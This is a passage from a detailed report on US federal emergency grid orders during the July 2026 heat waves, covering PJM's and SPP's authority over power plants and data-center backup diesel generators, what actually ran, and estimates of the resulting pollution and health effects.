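The heat outlasted both orders. On 2 July the department extended the power plant order through 6 July, and the next day PJM asked for the same end date for the backup generator order. PJM's *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) said that on the evening of 2 July it had been close to using the generators, "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen". It might have needed them if, for example, it had lost a large plant or power line. The department's extension left out this condition and described PJM as "nearly compelled" to use them.

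Wright extended the backup generator order to the end of 7 July, a day longer than PJM had requested, and gave no reason. Throughout 7 July, PJM could therefore have ordered data centers onto their diesel generators as a last resort, while the listed power plants were back under their normal permit limits. A modern gas plant that had used up its permitted hours would have had to stay off unless the department issued a new order.

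PJM applied again on 13 July, before another hot spell, and this time asked for powers over both listed plants and backup generators in one application. It forecast a peak of about 162,700 MW on 15 July. The application repeated the request for backup generators to run regardless of environmental limits, but left out the earlier mention of disconnecting customers and the 50 MW definition. The Department of Energy issued the combined order on 14 July, and its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for that order confirms that it covered both listed plants and backup generators.

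The order of 20 July went to a different grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), though it expired at the same minute as PJM's combined order. SPP runs two separate grid areas, and the Congressional Research Service places this order in the western one, which covers parts of Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming. This matches the warnings SPP issued for its western area on 19 and 20 July. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), SPP had declared both an EEA 3 and an EEA 2 on the day of the order.

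On 26 July SPP asked for a longer order, this time verbally. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026) covered SPP's western and eastern areas for a little over eight days. The eastern area includes all or part of 14 states from Montana to Louisiana, and the western area adds Arizona, Colorado and Utah. These are the 17 states in the title of the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026). The order took effect before the list of power plants was ready and provided for SPP to supply it later.

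| Order | Grid operator | What it covered | In force (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202-26-32 and 32A (power plant order) | PJM | Listed power plants | 30 June to 6 July |
| 202-26-33 and 33A (backup generator order) | PJM | Backup generators | 30 June to 7 July |
| 202-26-35 (combined order) | PJM | Both | 14 to 21 July |
| 202-26-36 | SPP, western area | Both | 20 to 21 July |
| 202-26-37 | SPP, both areas | Both | 26 July to 3 August |

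All the PJM orders started and ended at 11:59 p.m., except the power plant extension, which took effect when Wright issued it. PJM therefore had authority to call on backup generators for exactly 14 days in July, in two separate weeks. All the orders were far shorter than the 90-day limit. The Congressional Research Service also lists a July heat wave order for the Carolinas. It counts seven orders over the summer that covered backup generators, and says it is "unclear" how much the generators were actually used.

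### Do emergency hours count toward a yearly cap?

Many permit caps apply over a rolling period, such as any 12 consecutive months. Suppose a permit allows an engine to run for 50 hours in 12 months, and the engine has already run for 30 when the grid operator directs it to run for another 25. The total of 55 hours exceeds the cap, but Section 202(c) excuses the breach because the owner had to comply with the order.

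In August the owner runs a routine one-hour test. If the emergency hours don't count toward the limit, the total is 31. If they still count, the total is 56 and the test breaks the limit. The order didn't make the test necessary, so the legal protection may not cover it. An owner who expected the emergency hours to count might reasonably worry about answering a call.

NRG Energy, a power company whose plants were subject to one of PJM's January orders, asked the Department of Energy to settle whether emissions, hours and fuel from running under an order count toward a rolling limit. On 4 February, in the department's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), Wright agreed with NRG that they cannot. He reasoned that the statute protects any action necessary to comply with an order, and that this protection applies against "any" environmental law, including limits on hours, emissions and fuel.

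I<br>

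## What ran in July 2026

PJM did not direct any data center or other large customer onto backup generators in July 2026. Power plants ran beyond their permit limits in both of the month's heat waves, and some customers started their own generators because they had signed up for demand response. The biggest switch to backup power came on the morning of 22 July, when a power line failed in northern Virginia and data centers disconnected themselves from the grid without any order to do so.

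### The evening of 2 July

The first heat wave peaked on 2 July, when PJM's average temperature, weighted by electricity demand, reached a record 97°F. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a presentation by PJM's senior manager of dispatch, reports that metered demand peaked at 162,713 MW at 5:55 p.m. PJM estimates that demand would have reached 168,158 MW without demand response, above the August 2006 record of 165,563 MW. A PJM spokesman told Micek (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that the estimate would take 60 days to confirm, and PJM was still calling the new record preliminary in mid-October.

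As demand neared its peak, some plants tripped offline at around 5 p.m., according to a PJM statement that Micek quotes. Outages at the peak totaled 18,363 MW, about 3,500 MW more than at the previous day's peak. Outages averaged 12,800 MW on the ten highest summer peak days of the last three years.

The area around Baltimore, Washington and the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, also faced a limit on how much power it could import. Much of its power arrives over a limited set of long-distance lines, and voltage at the receiving end can collapse if those lines carry too much, so PJM caps the flow. PJM (2026) had named imports into this area as a risk when it applied for the backup generator order on 27 June, and the flow reached the cap on 2 July.

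PJM (2026) logged each emergency step in its operations summary for July. The demand response times in the table also draw on *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026), a presentation by PJM's manager of demand side markets.

| Time on 2 July | What PJM did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called demand response customers who get two hours' notice | All of PJM |
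| 12:30 p.m. | Called those who get one hour's notice | All of PJM |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called those who get 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones (western zones at 4:45) |
| 5:00 p.m. | Declared an EEA 2 and called emergency demand response | All of PJM |
| 5:18 p.m. | Declared a maximum generation emergency | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:32 p.m. | Warned large loads that it might direct them onto backup generators | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
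| 5:36 p.m. | Told all plants to go to full output and all demand response customers to cut use immediately | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion |
| 8:20 p.m. | Ended the backup generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 9:30 p.m. | Released the last demand response customers | All of PJM |

PJM warned large loads 32 minutes after declaring an EEA 2. It never issued the "action" that would have given them 15 minutes to switch to backup generation, and it never declared an EEA 3.

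It's slightly unclear which data centers were supposed to get ready. The log lists the Mid-Atlantic and Southern regions, the first of which includes New Jersey and much of Pennsylvania. But PJM said publicly that the trouble was in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones. A data center in New Jersey was therefore inside the area in the log but far from the lines that worried PJM.

The warning lasted almost two and a half hours past the peak because solar output fell as the sun went down. At the 5:55 peak, PJM's plants other than wind and solar had to supply 148,990 MW. That figure later rose to 153,498 MW, even though total demand was falling.

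On 3 July, PJM issued a second warning, for Dominion only, which lasted from 5:22 to 7:50 p.m. Micek and other accounts of the heat wave mention only the first. Demand across PJM was lower that day, but demand in Dominion's zone reached a record 25,192 MW, according to the utility's slides in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

PJM told the Energy Department on 3 July that it might have needed the backup generators if something else had failed, and Dajewski said PJM had used every generator available. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) disputes that the grid was near its limits. The association, whose members pay for PJM's capacity, calculated that PJM held about 6,500 MW more operating reserves than it required during the hottest hours, and that reserves were 55 percent above the requirement at the tightest point.

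Both accounts could be right, because spare capacity in Ohio is little help to northern Virginia once the lines between them are full. The most drastic step in PJM's log, at 5:36 p.m., applied only to the three constrained zones. The association's figures are a fair objection to any claim that PJM as a whole was about to run out of power, but they don't show that Virginia had the same spare capacity.

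### No call in July or since

The clearest statement that PJM never used its authority came on 15 October, just after it received its ninth backup generator order of the year. Souder (2026), PJM's head of system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM "did not use that authority and has not done so to date". This covers July and also settles the question for May, where some doubt remained because PJM had not commented.

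Jeffrey Shields, the PJM spokesman, had earlier said the same about early July (Storrow, 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in a region that includes much of PJM, also found in an earlier review of both heat waves that PJM had not gone beyond the warning (Hanson, 2026, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*).

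The Department of Energy page for the backup generator order lists no notice from PJM that it had used any generators. This is only weak evidence that PJM used none, because the department's page for the power plant order doesn't list PJM's daily reports either, and PJM certainly used that order.

PJM warned data centers in July that it might tell them to switch to backup power, but it did not tell them to do so. *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business article from the day of the peak, correctly describes an authority that "could" reduce some data centers' use of grid power. Readers could easily think PJM gave the order, because data center generators did run in Virginia on 3 July and people photographed the smoke, but those generators were running for demand response.

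### Power plants beyond their limits

The power plant order got a lot of use, unlike the backup generator order. In early July, 94 units at 17 plants ran beyond their permit limits for a total of 1,107 hours, according to Dajewski, based on data that owners gave PJM. These units had a combined capacity of about 3.25 GW, though they may never have all been running at once.

Most of the plants that PJM listed did not need the waiver. By the end of the first heat wave, the list covered 594 units with about 20.4 GW of capacity, and about a sixth of that capacity exceeded its emission limits. Dajewski said that generators' emission limits, and getting owners to report them to PJM, were one of the week's challenges, which may explain why the list grew so fast.

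The 1 July version of PJM's *Exhibit A* (2026) has just over 80 entries and indicates what kinds of plants were involved. Nearly all burn natural gas, many can also burn oil, and none burns coal. A large share are combustion turbines that mainly run when demand is high. The entries range from the 984 MW Wildcat Point gas plant in Maryland to two 11 MW sets of diesel generators at the Keystone and Conemaugh power stations in Pennsylvania. Those diesel generators have a cap on operating hours over any 12 months, much like the cap on a data center's generators.

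The other limits on the list vary a good deal:

- Many turbines, including those at Springdale in Pennsylvania and Riverside in Kentucky, have a limit on NOx in each hour.
- The four turbines at Lemoyne in Ohio have a cap on tons of NOx over 12 months.
- Cumberland and Sherman in New Jersey may burn only so much fuel during the ozone season.
- A turbine in Aquasco, Maryland, needs water injection, which cools the flame and so reduces NOx, to meet its limit.
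- The Sandy Ridge wind farm in Pennsylvania has to hold its turbines still in light winds to protect birds and bats.

A unit running "beyond its permit limits" did not always pollute more. A wind farm that runs despite its bat restrictions, for example, emits no air pollution. At the other plants, the extra pollution depended on which limit they exceeded and by how much. PJM's total counts an hour slightly above an hourly NOx limit the same as an hour far above it.

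PJM's daily reports to the Energy Department give the units' names and hours, but not the limit exceeded or by how much. PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for 6 July lists two units. Cordova, a gas plant in Illinois, ran for 24 hours. The entry for unit 4 at the Wagner plant near Baltimore is garbled but appears to be for one hour. That is consistent with PJM's *Compliance Report re: Wagner Unit 4* (2026), which shows the unit running for the first ten minutes of the day under a separate emergency order about its annual operating limit.

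A search found no reports for 1 to 5 July, though PJM may have filed them. They matter more than the 6 July report because nearly all of the 1,107 hours must fall in those five days. The list shows which plants could have exceeded their limits on the evening of 2 July, but it is unclear which ones did.

### The second heat wave

The grid was under less strain from 14 to 17 July. Demand peaked at 159,021 MW in the hour to 6 p.m. on 15 July. Smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada then spread over the region and kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast, according to *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). The smoke reduced both solar output and the need for air conditioning. PJM declared an EEA 1 for 15 and 16 July but no higher alert. It logged no demand response call or backup generator warning in those four days.

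Even so, more power plant capacity ran beyond its limits in this second period than in early July. Press coverage of the heat mostly cites the 3.25 GW figure, which leaves out the second period.

| | Early July | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Units on PJM's list | 594 at 51 plants | 609 at 58 plants |
| Listed capacity | about 20.4 GW | about 25.3 GW |
| Units that exceeded limits | 94 at 17 plants | 23 at 20 plants |
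| Capacity of those units | about 3.25 GW | about 5.47 GW |
| Hours beyond limits | 1,107 | 692 |
| Average per unit | 12 hours | 30 hours |

In mid-July fewer units exceeded their limits, but they were much larger on average (about 240 MW, compared with 35 MW) and ran longer. Adding the two periods' capacity figures would double-count at least Cordova and Wagner 4, which appear in both.

The one daily report from this period that turned up in the same search, PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for 16 July, accounts for 212 of the 692 hours. It lists 15 units:

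| Plant | State | Units | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Bethel | Pennsylvania | 3 | 24 |
| Martins Creek | Pennsylvania | 2 | 24 |
| Cordova | Illinois | 1 | 24 |
| Wagner | Maryland | 1 | 18 |
| Dover | Delaware | 1 | 13 |
| Delta | Pennsylvania | 1 | 10 |
| Kent | Delaware | 1 | 6 |
| Lincoln | Illinois | 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Sandy Ridge 2 (wind) | Pennsylvania | 1 | 4 |

Delta's entry covers an 825 MW gas and oil plant whose carbon monoxide limit constrains it at peak output, so ten hours beyond its limits is roughly what one would expect on a hot day. The six units with 24 hours are harder to explain, because demand falls sharply overnight. They had probably passed a cap on total hours, fuel or tons emitted over a longer period, after which every further hour of operation is over the limit, even when demand is low. PJM had told owners that it needed listed plants from 15 through 17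 July and did not specify afternoons.

Smoke had already made air quality poor across much of the region on 16 July. The power plant waiver has no exception for days with poor air quality.

### Customer generators in demand response

Customers' own generators did run in early July, under PJM's ordinary demand response programs and their usual permits.

According to Baker, PJM called emergency demand response, its class for generators that must wait for an EEA 2, across its whole territory on both days:

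| | 2 July | 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| PJM gave notice | 5:00 p.m. | 2:00 p.m. |
| Customers with 30 minutes' notice started | 5:30 p.m. | 2:30 p.m. |
| Customers with one hour's notice started | 6:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. |
| Customers with two hours' notice started | 7:00 p.m. | 4:00 p.m. |
| PJM released them | 9:00 p.m. | 8:45 p.m. |

The quickest group could have run for up to three and a half hours on 2 July and six and a quarter hours on 3 July. The second day gets much less attention because demand was lower, but for these generators it was the longer one, and much more of it was in strong sunlight. (In the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones on 2 July, the 5:36 p.m. instruction told slower customers to cut use immediately too.)

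The figures usually cited for these calls are 6,113 MW for 2 July and 5,037 MW for 3 July. Micek and Hanson both describe the first as an estimate of how demand response performed. Baker describes the figures as the average reductions that curtailment service providers, the companies that enroll customers, said they expected to deliver between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. The providers had until 14 September to submit meter data showing customers' actual reductions.

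The figures also cover more than generators. They combine the emergency class with pre-emergency demand response, which includes everything else, even generators whose permits don't require an EEA 2. Neither Baker nor Dajewski splits the total by method, so it is only an upper limit on how much customer generation ran.

Data centers' share is even less certain. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026), citing information published by PJM, reports that they make up about 5 percent of those enrolled in PJM's demand response programs. If they also made up 5 percent of the megawatts, they would account for about 300 MW on 2 July and 250 MW on 3 July. But if the 5 percent is a count of customers, the true figures could be much higher, because a data center uses far more power than a typical store or office building. Some data centers would also have cut their computing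 work instead of starting engines.

At least one data center ran its diesel generators. Business Insider saw video and photographs of dark smoke above ACC9, a Digital Realty building in Ashburn, on 3 July, when the temperature there reached 102°F. Digital Realty said it had turned on its generators as part of a PJM program to reduce load during peak demand. It is unclear whether ACC9 was in the emergency class and therefore had to wait for the 2 p.m. call before running its engines.

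It is unclear whether all emergency engines could legally run in response to the calls, because under the federal engine rules an EEA 2 alone does not let them run for demand response. Owners around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory would have had a reasonable case for using the 50-hour allowance for local grid problems on the evening of 2 July, when PJM was trying to prevent a voltage collapse there. Owners in Illinois would have had a much weaker case. Nothing suggests that a regulator has looked into this.

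Some customers may also have run generators because power was expensive. Under PJM's economic demand response program, customers can choose to cut their use when the price makes it worthwhile. The day-ahead price at PJM's main western trading hub averaged $479.27 per megawatt-hour in peak hours on 2 July, a summer record. A large diesel generator burns roughly 67 gallons to make a megawatt-hour, so that price would cover its fuel if diesel cost less than about $7 a gallon. Only non-emergency engines are allowed to run for this reason, and how many did is unknown.

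PJM activated demand response on only eight days in the ten years from 2015 to 2024, but on 15 days between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026, according to Souder.

### The line failure on 22 July

Eight hours after the combined order expired, data centers in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of load onto backup power on their own. It was the largest such transfer PJM has experienced, according to Wharton, its manager of reliability engineering.

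A conductor on a 230-kilovolt Dominion line pulled out of its fitting at 7:56 a.m. Dominion's preliminary finding is that badly tightened bolts had caused the fitting to overheat. The line's protection worked as designed and cut off the fault within a few hundredths of a second. But each attempt to restore the line disturbed the voltage again, and about 2,970 MW of load switched to backup power within half a minute. The sudden drop in demand pushed grid voltage too high, and about another 1,100 MW left the grid a minute later.

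The grid could still supply these data centers. According to PJM, their protection systems monitor voltage for sudden or abnormal changes and may switch a site to its own generators even after a routine fault that the grid has cleared correctly. Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

This makes the 22 July event the largest known use of data center backup power that month, probably by a wide margin, but it was brief. If all 3,800 MW had stayed on generators for the full half hour, the generators would have produced about 1.9 gigawatt-hours. A demand response customer on 3 July could have run its generators for 12 times as long.

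The event also gives some idea of what a call under the backup generator order could have achieved. Roughly a third of PJM's 11,000 MW or so of data center load moved to backup power in under two minutes, in the area where PJM had been shortest of supply on 2 July. That is good evidence that the equipment works on a large scale, but it is less useful as a guide to how data center staff would respond to a telephone call and a 15-minute deadline, since nobody had to decide anything. PJM would also have wanted a slower transfer, because the sudden loss of load caused problems of its own.

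### Outside PJM

It is not clear whether the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) used its authority to call on backup generators. Unlike PJM, SPP had declared an EEA 3 in its western area on 20 July, which met the condition for calling on them there. But an EEA 3 does not require a call, and the area has far fewer data centers than northern Virginia. The Congressional Research Service's finding that generator use over the summer was "unclear" is the best available assessment for both SPP and the July order in the Carolinas.

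The same heat wave strained the grids in New York and the Midwest. New York's demand peaked at around 31 GW on 2 July, and the Midwest's reached 121 GW on 30 June, its highest in at least a decade, according to Storrow. Both grids kept running, but parts of New York, Michigan and Wisconsin lost power. In Queens, the utility Consolidated Edison shut off power to 9,800 customers because of the heat. Any of those customers with a backup generator could have started it without a federal order.

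## How much pollution the generators could have caused

Nobody measured the exhaust from data center generators in July 2026, so any figure for what a call would have released is an estimate. If 1,000 MW of Tier 2 diesels had run for four hours, they would have emitted about 28 tons of NOx. That is a little over half of what all sources in Northern Virginia, including cars and trucks, emit on an average day. Tier 4 engines would have emitted about 3 tons. (These are US tons of 2,000 pounds, the unit that air permits use.)

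### How many generators Virginia has permitted

The most widely quoted count is 10,500 diesel generators with a combined capacity of nearly 27 GW. Sierra Club's press release *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) puts all of them in Northern Virginia. That appears to be a mistake, because the survey it is based on, Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, gives about 10,500 for the whole state. Better Data Center Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers* has the same totals for Virginia at the end of 2025.

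Even so, most of the generators are probably in Northern Virginia. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) lists roughly 195 permits as of 8 September, about 170 of them issued by the agency's northern office. But that office also covers counties as far south as Louisa and Caroline, and Microsoft has a large cluster in Mecklenburg County, on the North Carolina border. The list doesn't give how many generators each site has, so it can't be used to confirm any of the totals.

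Other counts attributed to DEQ's records vary widely. *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026) reported more than 8,000 on 1 July. Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting Transparency* (2026) gives more than 13,000 in August, and Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* uses the same number. DEQ issued or revised more than 40 data center permits between January and August 2026, which may explain much of the rise from 10,500. The total is likely to keep growing, since another 19 applications would add 2.8 GW and up to 671 tons of NOx a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law*.

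These totals include spares and generators that owners have not installed yet. The 27 GW is more than twice the roughly 11 GW that all data centers in PJM draw from the grid, so the whole fleet could never run at full power at once.

The Better Data Center Project estimates that diesel capacity at US data centers grew from 20 GW in 2018 to 55 GW in 2024. Energy Secretary Wright gave a much lower figure, 35 GW, for data centers and other large sites combined.

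### What the permits allow and what the generators emit

The Sierra Club reports that permits across Virginia allow data center generators to emit nearly 13,000 tons of NOx and more than 650 tons of particles a year. The NOx total is about what all the power plants supplying Virginia's grid emitted in 2025, according to the group's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026). Amazon alone holds permits for 4,200 or 4,400 tons, as the group's pages give different figures. About three dozen sources in Sterling, just north of Dulles Airport, may together emit more than 3,000 tons.

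The Sierra Club doesn't give a separate total for Northern Virginia. The state's legislative research agency estimated a worst case of 9,000 tons. Multiplying the statewide total by the northern office's share of permits gives about 11,000 tons, so the true figure is probably around that.

Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped DEQ's figures for 138 data centers in Northern Virginia and found that they actually emitted 4 to 7 percent of what their permits allow. If the permits allow 9,000 tons of NOx a year, the data centers emitted 360 to 630 tons a year, or 1 to 1.7 tons on an average day. They accounted for 11 percent of the region's NOx from stationary sources, and would account for 74 percent if they all reached their permit limits. Their NOx emissions more than doubled between 2015 and 2023, and some sites already emit 30 percent or more of what their permits allow.

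(The university's summary has two slips. It writes "nitrous oxide", a different gas, where it clearly means nitrogen oxides. It also has most sites running their generators about 5 percent of the time, which would be over 400 hours a year. It more likely means 5 percent of the permitted time, or around 25 hours.)

Ivy Main, a Virginia environmental columnist, points out in *VA DEQ* (2026) that a site could use up its yearly limit in a few very dirty days. Main doesn't say how many, but two Amazon permits in Sterling allow an estimate. Both cap NOx at 96.03 tons a year, one for 69 uncontrolled generators and the other for 29. At 2.5 MW each and the Tier 2 limit, the 69 generators would emit about 1.2 tons an hour at full load and reach the cap after 79 hours, or a little over three days. The 29 generators could run for nearly eight days.

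Main is right, but a four-hour emergency call at full load would use only about 5 percent of the larger site's yearly tonnage cap. For a Tier 2 site that had run little earlier in the year, the cap would rarely have mattered, and the definition of an emergency was the bigger obstacle to helping the grid.

### A worked example: 1,000 MW for four hours

This example is hypothetical because PJM never directed any data center to run its generators and never said how many megawatts such an order would have covered. A thousand megawatts is about a quarter of the load that switched to backup power by itself on 22 July.

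Running 1,000 MW for four hours produces 4,000 megawatt-hours, or 4 million kilowatt-hours. Multiplying that by the federal limit for each engine class gives the emissions:

| | Calculation | Metric tons | US tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2, NOx | 4,000,000 kWh × 6.4 g | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Tier 2, PM2.5 | 4,000,000 kWh × 0.20 g | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Tier 4, NOx | 4,000,000 kWh × 0.67 g | 2.68 | 2.95 |
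| Tier 4, PM2.5 | 4,000,000 kWh × 0.03 g | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The calculation makes three simplifications. It counts the whole Tier 2 limit for combined NOx and hydrocarbons as NOx, which is nearly accurate for a diesel engine. It counts all particles as PM2.5, which is also nearly accurate. It leaves out losses in the generator itself, and including them would raise every figure in the table by about 5 percent.

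The best available baseline for daily NOx emissions comes from the legislative research agency. Its worst case of 9,000 tons was about half of what all sources in Northern Virginia typically emit in a year, which implies normal emissions of about 18,000 tons a year, or 49 tons a day. The Tier 2 example adds 57 percent to an average day's emissions, and the Tier 4 example adds 6 percent. Over the four hours in the example, the Tier 2 engines would emit 28 tons, compared with the region's normal 8 tons or so.

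A real call would have reached a mix of engines. More than 70 percent of Virginia's data center diesel capacity is Tier 2, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. With 70 percent Tier 2 and 30 percent Tier 4, the engines in the example would have emitted about 21 tons of NOx. If the 3,800 MW that left the grid on 22 July had all run on Tier 2 engines for four hours, those engines would have emitted about 107 tons, more than two normal days' worth.

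The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what did happen in July:

- On 22 July, data centers generated at most about 1.9 gigawatt-hours. If every engine was Tier 2 and exactly at the limit, that would be 13 tons of NOx.
- On 2 and 3 July, data centers may have supplied around 300 MW and 250 MW of PJM's demand response. If all of that came from Tier 2 diesels running for the longest possible time, it would be about 18 tons over the two days, spread across PJM's whole territory. This estimate is much weaker, because the megawatts are themselves a guess.

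Diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as gas plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*. That range is only plausible for modern gas plants with catalysts. The gap would be much smaller for old turbines that run only at peak times, and PJM's list of power plants included many of those.

### Why real exhaust differs from the limit

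The federal limit applies to a weighted average over several loads in a laboratory test, so an engine can exceed it at some loads and still comply. The example could overestimate emissions, because manufacturers usually leave some margin below the limit, or underestimate them, because a large diesel's NOx rate at full load can be above its average.

Regulators don't know a generator's actual emissions when they write its permit, because nobody can test the stack until the generator is installed. They usually start from the manufacturer's data, and many permits then require a test on site. Williams Mullen notes that generators often run below full load in an outage and so emit less per hour than the permit assumes. But at very light loads, a diesel generator burns its fuel less completely and can produce more soot per kilowatt-hour.

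Tier 4 engines can emit more than the table suggests on a short run, because their catalysts could take a noticeable part of a four-hour call to warm up. Emissions also depend on the fuel. In tests by Rolls-Royce, which makes generators, replacing diesel with treated vegetable oil cut NOx by 8 percent and particles by 50 to 80 percent.

These factors could easily change the 28-ton figure by a fifth or more in either direction, but they would not eliminate the nearly tenfold difference in NOx between Tier 2 and Tier 4.

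### Close to the generators

A regional total understates the effect on the streets nearest the generators. A power plant sends its exhaust up a tall stack, and the plume spreads out before much of it reaches the ground. Data center generators release their exhaust from short stacks beside or on top of a building, where the wind can pull it down into the sheltered air just downwind of the building. One-third of Virginia's data centers are within 500 feet of homes or schools, according to state auditors cited by Wittenberg and Storrow.

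The sites are also close to each other. *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026), the white paper behind the university's summary, found that some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers already have at least as much exposure to emissions from the data centers as from Dominion's Possum Point power station. The ten most affected neighborhoods were all in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Exposure was higher where incomes and education levels were lower, but the paper found no such link with race.

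Those figures cover a whole year, during which sites mostly test their generators a few at a time. In a call, a neighborhood could get a sizable share of a year's exhaust in one evening. For a site that normally runs each generator 25 hours a year, a four-hour call would add 16 percent to its running time. Its annual exhaust could rise by much more than 16 percent, because data centers emit in a year only about as much as their generators would in 4 to 6 hours at full load. The federal limits for NO2 include a one-hour standard of 100 parts per billion (ppb) because short exposures can irritate the lungs. Annual averages would not show a few hours above that level.

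The weather on 2 July favored ozone, but PJM didn't warn large loads until the early evening. If it had then called on their backup generators, they would have emitted most of their NOx too late to form much ozone that day. The demand response generators that ran on the afternoon of 3 July were a bigger concern for ozone.

### Health studies

The Sierra Club estimated that Virginia's data center generators would cause as many as 177 premature deaths a year if every site emitted as much as its permit allows. It used COBRA, an EPA screening model that converts changes in a county's yearly emissions into deaths and illnesses. To emit that much, all 27 GW of generators would have to run at full load for the equivalent of about 90 hours a year. If the sites emitted 4 to 7 percent of what their permits allow, as the university's researchers found, the same method would give roughly 7 to 12 deaths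 a year.

The four-hour Tier 2 example, scaled down in proportion, comes to between 0.2 and 0.4 deaths. COBRA isn't built for single evenings, and this scaling doesn't account for heat, wind or who lives nearby. But it suggests the right order of magnitude for one call of this size and helps explain why repeated use matters more than a single evening.

In a second study, done for the Piedmont Environmental Council, Cork and Dominici of EmPower Analytics Group modeled PM2.5 from the Vantage VA2 data center in Loudoun, which generates its own power with gas turbines and also has diesel generators. They assumed that the site emitted the maximum its permit allows all year. Virginia DEQ (2026) replied in April that this appeared to overstate actual emissions. Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) responded that DEQ had considered whether the site complied with its permit, while the study had examined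 how the permitted emissions would affect people's health.

Pollution ought to be safe at the level a permit allows, so it is reasonable to model that maximum. But the maximum is a poor guide to the actual pollution from a backup fleet that emits about a twentieth of what its permits allow. The Vantage results are also of little use for estimating pollution in a grid emergency, because they cover turbines that run all year, while backup diesels would run for an evening.

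The Virginia Conservation Network makes a stronger claim. It says Virginia Commonwealth University research showed that running the generators for one hour a week affects public health as much as five large gas-fired power plants. The university's own summary of its research compares emissions but doesn't include this health comparison. If the generators ran at full load for an hour a week, or 52 hours a year, they would emit roughly ten times as much as they do now.

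Other recent reports are less specific. The American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) lists clusters of diesel generators as a source of NOx and carcinogenic soot. The Washington Post analyzed Virginia's permits and found that the generators could worsen respiratory health, according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026). Environment America's May 2026 report examined data centers' use of diesel generators and questioned whether regulators should let large customers switch to them when the grid is short of power. MyChesCo's *PJM Data Center Waiver Raises Health Concerns in Heat Wave* (2026) describes that report but cites no estimate from it of tons of pollution or number of illnesses.

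None of this work models hundreds of generators starting together on one hot evening, which is the case that matters for July. Doing so would require an hourly dispersion model with each stack's location and height, the evening's wind, and a list of the engines likely to run. DEQ already has much of this information in its permit files.

### Air quality from 1 to 5 July

Air quality agencies expected unhealthy air for much of the first heat wave. In their alerts, Code Orange means the air is unhealthy for sensitive groups, Code Red means it is unhealthy for everyone, and Code Purple means it is very unhealthy.

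| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Code Orange for Philadelphia and its suburbs (ozone) and for the Baltimore area |
| 4 July | Code Purple for Washington, D.C. |
| 5 July | Code Red for Washington's Maryland suburbs, Code Orange for the Baltimore area |

The Philadelphia alert is the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Declares Code Orange Air Quality Alert for Ozone* (2026), which lists sun and temperatures above 100°F as the causes. The National Weather Service (2026) relayed the Baltimore alert for 2 July. The other alerts are in the National Weather Service's *Air Quality Alert Is in Effect for Saturday July 4 2026* (2026), *AQI Alerts for Beltsville, MD* (2026) and *AQI Alerts for Woodstock, MD* (2026).

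These forecasts were made the day before, and the month's readings were milder than the forecasts might suggest. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Washington DC, July 2026* (2026) lists three days above the Code Orange threshold in its preliminary data, two for ozone and two for fine particles, with one day counting for both. Baltimore had seven, four for ozone and three for particles, according to Maryland Department of the Environment's *Baltimore, July 2026* (2026). Those counts include the days of wildfire smoke. Washington had four ozone days in 2026 through the end of July. It had five in all of 2025, according to Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments' *2025 ozone data shows continued progress in regional air quality* (2025).

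The readings closest to the data centers come from a network of small sensors around Ashburn and Sterling that measure carbon monoxide, NO2 and PM2.5. DEQ set up the network with an EPA grant to find out whether the area needs additional permanent monitors (Virginia DEQ, *Data Center Air Monitoring Project*). One sensor stands beside a regulatory monitor at Broad Run High School in Ashburn.

Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* of 7 August 2026 shows low NO2 at every site. Averages since March were below 6 ppb, and 98 percent of hourly readings were below about 20 ppb, compared with the one-hour standard of 100 ppb. The average at the regulatory monitor was 3.5 ppb, down from 3.8 ppb in the 2 July edition, so July did not raise it.

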